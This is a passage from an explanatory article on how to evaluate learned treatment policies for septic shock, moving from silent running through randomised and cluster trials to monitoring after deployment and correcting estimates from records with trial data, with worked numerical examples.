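Two other trials address related questions. According to FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, the Cleveland Clinic plans to enrol 300 patients and use alerts in its record system to assign them to early or standard vasopressin. This pilot mainly tests whether the alerts can make the two groups' care differ. *Early multimodal vasopressor strategy in septic shock (TRICYCLE)* describes a trial comparing an early combination of vasopressors with adding them step by step. If the combination helps, the trial won't show how much of the benefit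 comes from the timing of vasopressin.

### From silent running to a randomised trial

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a September preprint, proposes six steps for evaluating a learned policy. The first four are to define the decision, check whether the records can support the comparison, estimate the policy's value and look for conditions in which it fails. The fifth is to test the policy in real care, and the sixth is to monitor it afterwards. Zhao also wants each study to state the highest step it has reached, so that readers don't mistake a good score on past data for a clinical result. The proposal comes from one author's selective review, and nobody has shown that following it leads to safer policies.

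Testing in real care can begin with silent running, in which the policy generates recommendations for current patients but nobody treating them sees the output. This can show whether blood results arrive in time, how often the recommendations differ from doctors' decisions and whether any would have been dangerous. Researchers can also ask doctors to explain the differences while they still remember the patient, which may reveal information about severity that is missing from the records. Silent running can't show whether the policy saves lives. Comparing deaths between patients whose treatment happened to match the recommendations and those whose treatment did not would bring back confounding by indication.

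In the next stage, doctors see the advice and decide whether to follow it. Zhao calls this a joint human–AI policy, because patients' care depends on both the doctor and the program. Suppose the program recommends treating everyone, and doctors accept this for half of the patients they would otherwise have left untreated. The death rate falls from 22.5% to 20.75%, half the fall that full acceptance would bring. A trial would need about 17,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

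Overrides can also hide harm. Suppose the program recommends "never treat", and doctors follow it for mild cases but treat severe cases as before. The death rate rises only from 22.5% to 22.8%, which a trial would almost certainly miss. If another hospital's staff then followed the advice every time, 26.0% of their patients would die.

Researchers must therefore compare everyone assigned to the policy with everyone assigned to usual care, whether or not doctors followed the advice. In the same example, doctors leave 680 patients in every thousand untreated, as the program recommends, and 100 of them die (14.7%). An analyst who counted only those patients would conclude that "never treat" cuts the death rate by about a third, because doctors overrode the advice and treated most of the severe cases, which excludes them from the count.

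For the randomised stage, researchers can assign individual patients or whole hospitals. Assigning patients usually takes fewer of them, but a doctor who sees the advice for one patient may apply it to the next. Assigning hospitals reduces this problem, but patients at one hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information. If m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ the correlation between their outcomes, the required sample grows by a factor of:

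1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Peltan and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.003 between the outcomes of patients at the same hospital. With 300 patients per hospital and one fixed rule at each, a trial would need 1.9 times as many patients as one that randomized patients individually. Switching rules every month avoids much of this increase because each hospital provides patients for both groups. In VASSPR, however, doctors knew the current rule when they recorded septic shock as the reason for a vasopressor, and that entry determined who joined the trial. If the rule influenced what they recorded, the two groups could have included different kinds of patients.

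Learned policies have progressed furthest where mistakes do little harm. Zhao points to HeartSteps, which adapts phone messages to encourage physical activity. The project helped establish micro-randomised trials, which repeatedly randomise each person's treatment. These trials often measure a short-term response, such as walking after a message, rather than lasting health. Zhao also cites a test of reinforcement learning for anaesthesia in human volunteers. Studies of acute care commonly stop at estimates from one or two intensive-care databases. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the OVISS researchers plan to move their model from past records to clinical use.

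### What a policy trial leaves untested

A trial measures a policy's average effect, so it can miss advice that is dangerous for a small number of patients. Suppose one patient in 200 has an unusual combination of problems, and the policy's advice raises these patients' risk of death from 30% to 60%. A trial the size of VASSPR would have about ten such patients in each group. The bad advice would add three deaths to a group in which about 650 people die. Reviewing individual cases with clinicians is more likely to find the problem.

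Some advice is also unethical to test. Researchers could randomise patients in VASSPR because both thresholds were within normal practice. No researcher could ask doctors to leave dangerously low blood pressure untreated because a program scored that choice highly. Researchers can test the policy only on decisions where doctors already disagree, but then they learn nothing about its other advice. Doctors may also keep patients out of a trial when they feel sure of the right treatment, as many did in the early catheter trial.

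### Records made after deployment

Once a hospital adopts a policy, its new records reflect the policy's advice. Suppose it adopts "never treat", and doctors again override the advice only for severe cases. The new records look like this:

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 320 | 128 (40%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| Mild | 0 | – | 600 | 60 (10%) |
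| All | 320 | 128 (40%) | 680 | 100 (14.7%) |

The treatment's apparent harm has grown from 19.3 points to 25.3, so retraining the program on these records without severity would reinforce its mistake. Even if the hospital started recording severity now, adjusting for it wouldn't show how the treatment affects mild cases, because doctors no longer treat any of them and there would be no treated patients to compare with the untreated ones.

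The hospital can reduce this problem by storing each recommendation, whether the doctor saw it, what the doctor did and why. It can also keep assigning treatment at random in a small share of cases where both options are acceptable. Zhao recommends tracking overrides, outcomes and changes in the treatments patients receive, and conducting a new review or returning to the old system if these shift substantially. A change in the death rate after launch is not enough to judge the policy, because the patients or the rest of their care may have changed too.

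### Correcting estimates from records with trial data

The patients in a trial may differ from those a hospital treats. Suppose a trial enrols 100 severe and 900 mild patients. It finds an average benefit of 5.5 points, although the benefit among the thousand hospital patients is 7. An analyst can take the outcomes from the trial and the mix of patients from the hospital's records:

V(π) = Σ P(X = x in the hospital) × E[Y | T = π(x), X = x, in the trial]

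This gives the right answer if patients with the same recorded features would have the same average outcome under each treatment inside and outside the trial. The assumption fails if doctors kept the frailest of the severely ill patients out of the trial and the records don't include frailty. The trial must also include patients of every kind the hospital treats.

When no trial has addressed the exact question, an analyst can use a trial of a similar one to estimate the error in the records. The webinar from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy sets out a method called "benchmark, expand, calibrate". The analyst first copies a completed trial in the records. On the log scale, the estimate from the records is θ₁* = θ₁ + ξ₁, where θ₁ is the trial's result and ξ₁ is the net difference between them, from confounding or anything else. The analyst then uses the same data and methods for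 the new question. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is:

θ₂ ≈ θ₂* − ξ₁

Suppose a trial found a hazard ratio of 0.90 and the records gave 1.20 for the same question, inflating the ratio by a third. If the records give 1.10 for a new group of patients, correcting for the same inflation gives about 0.83, a benefit. But if the records inflate the ratio by only 10% in the new group, the true ratio is 1.00 and there is no benefit. The full method also scales ξ₁ for the precision of each study and treats it as uncertain.

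The correction assumes that the two errors are similar. The webinar's presenters call this assumption untestable and use the correction as a sensitivity analysis. The assumption is easier to defend when the new question is close to the old one, as in their example of moving from clot prevention after hip replacement to the same drugs after knee replacement. Moving to patients who have already had a clot, and to a different comparison drug, is a larger step and needs a stronger assumption.

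A treatment policy also needs the right correction for each kind of patient. In the earlier example with an imperfect severity flag, treatment appeared to raise the death rate by 8.1 points in flagged patients and 14.3 in unflagged ones. Suppose a trial shows an average benefit of 7 points, so the analyst subtracts 19.1 points from both figures. The corrected benefits are 11.0 points for flagged patients and 4.8 for unflagged ones, while the true benefits are 9.2 and 5.8. Both estimates now correctly show a benefit, but if side effects made treatment worthwhile only for a benefit above 5 points, the corrected policy would still wrongly withhold it from the 640 unflagged patients.
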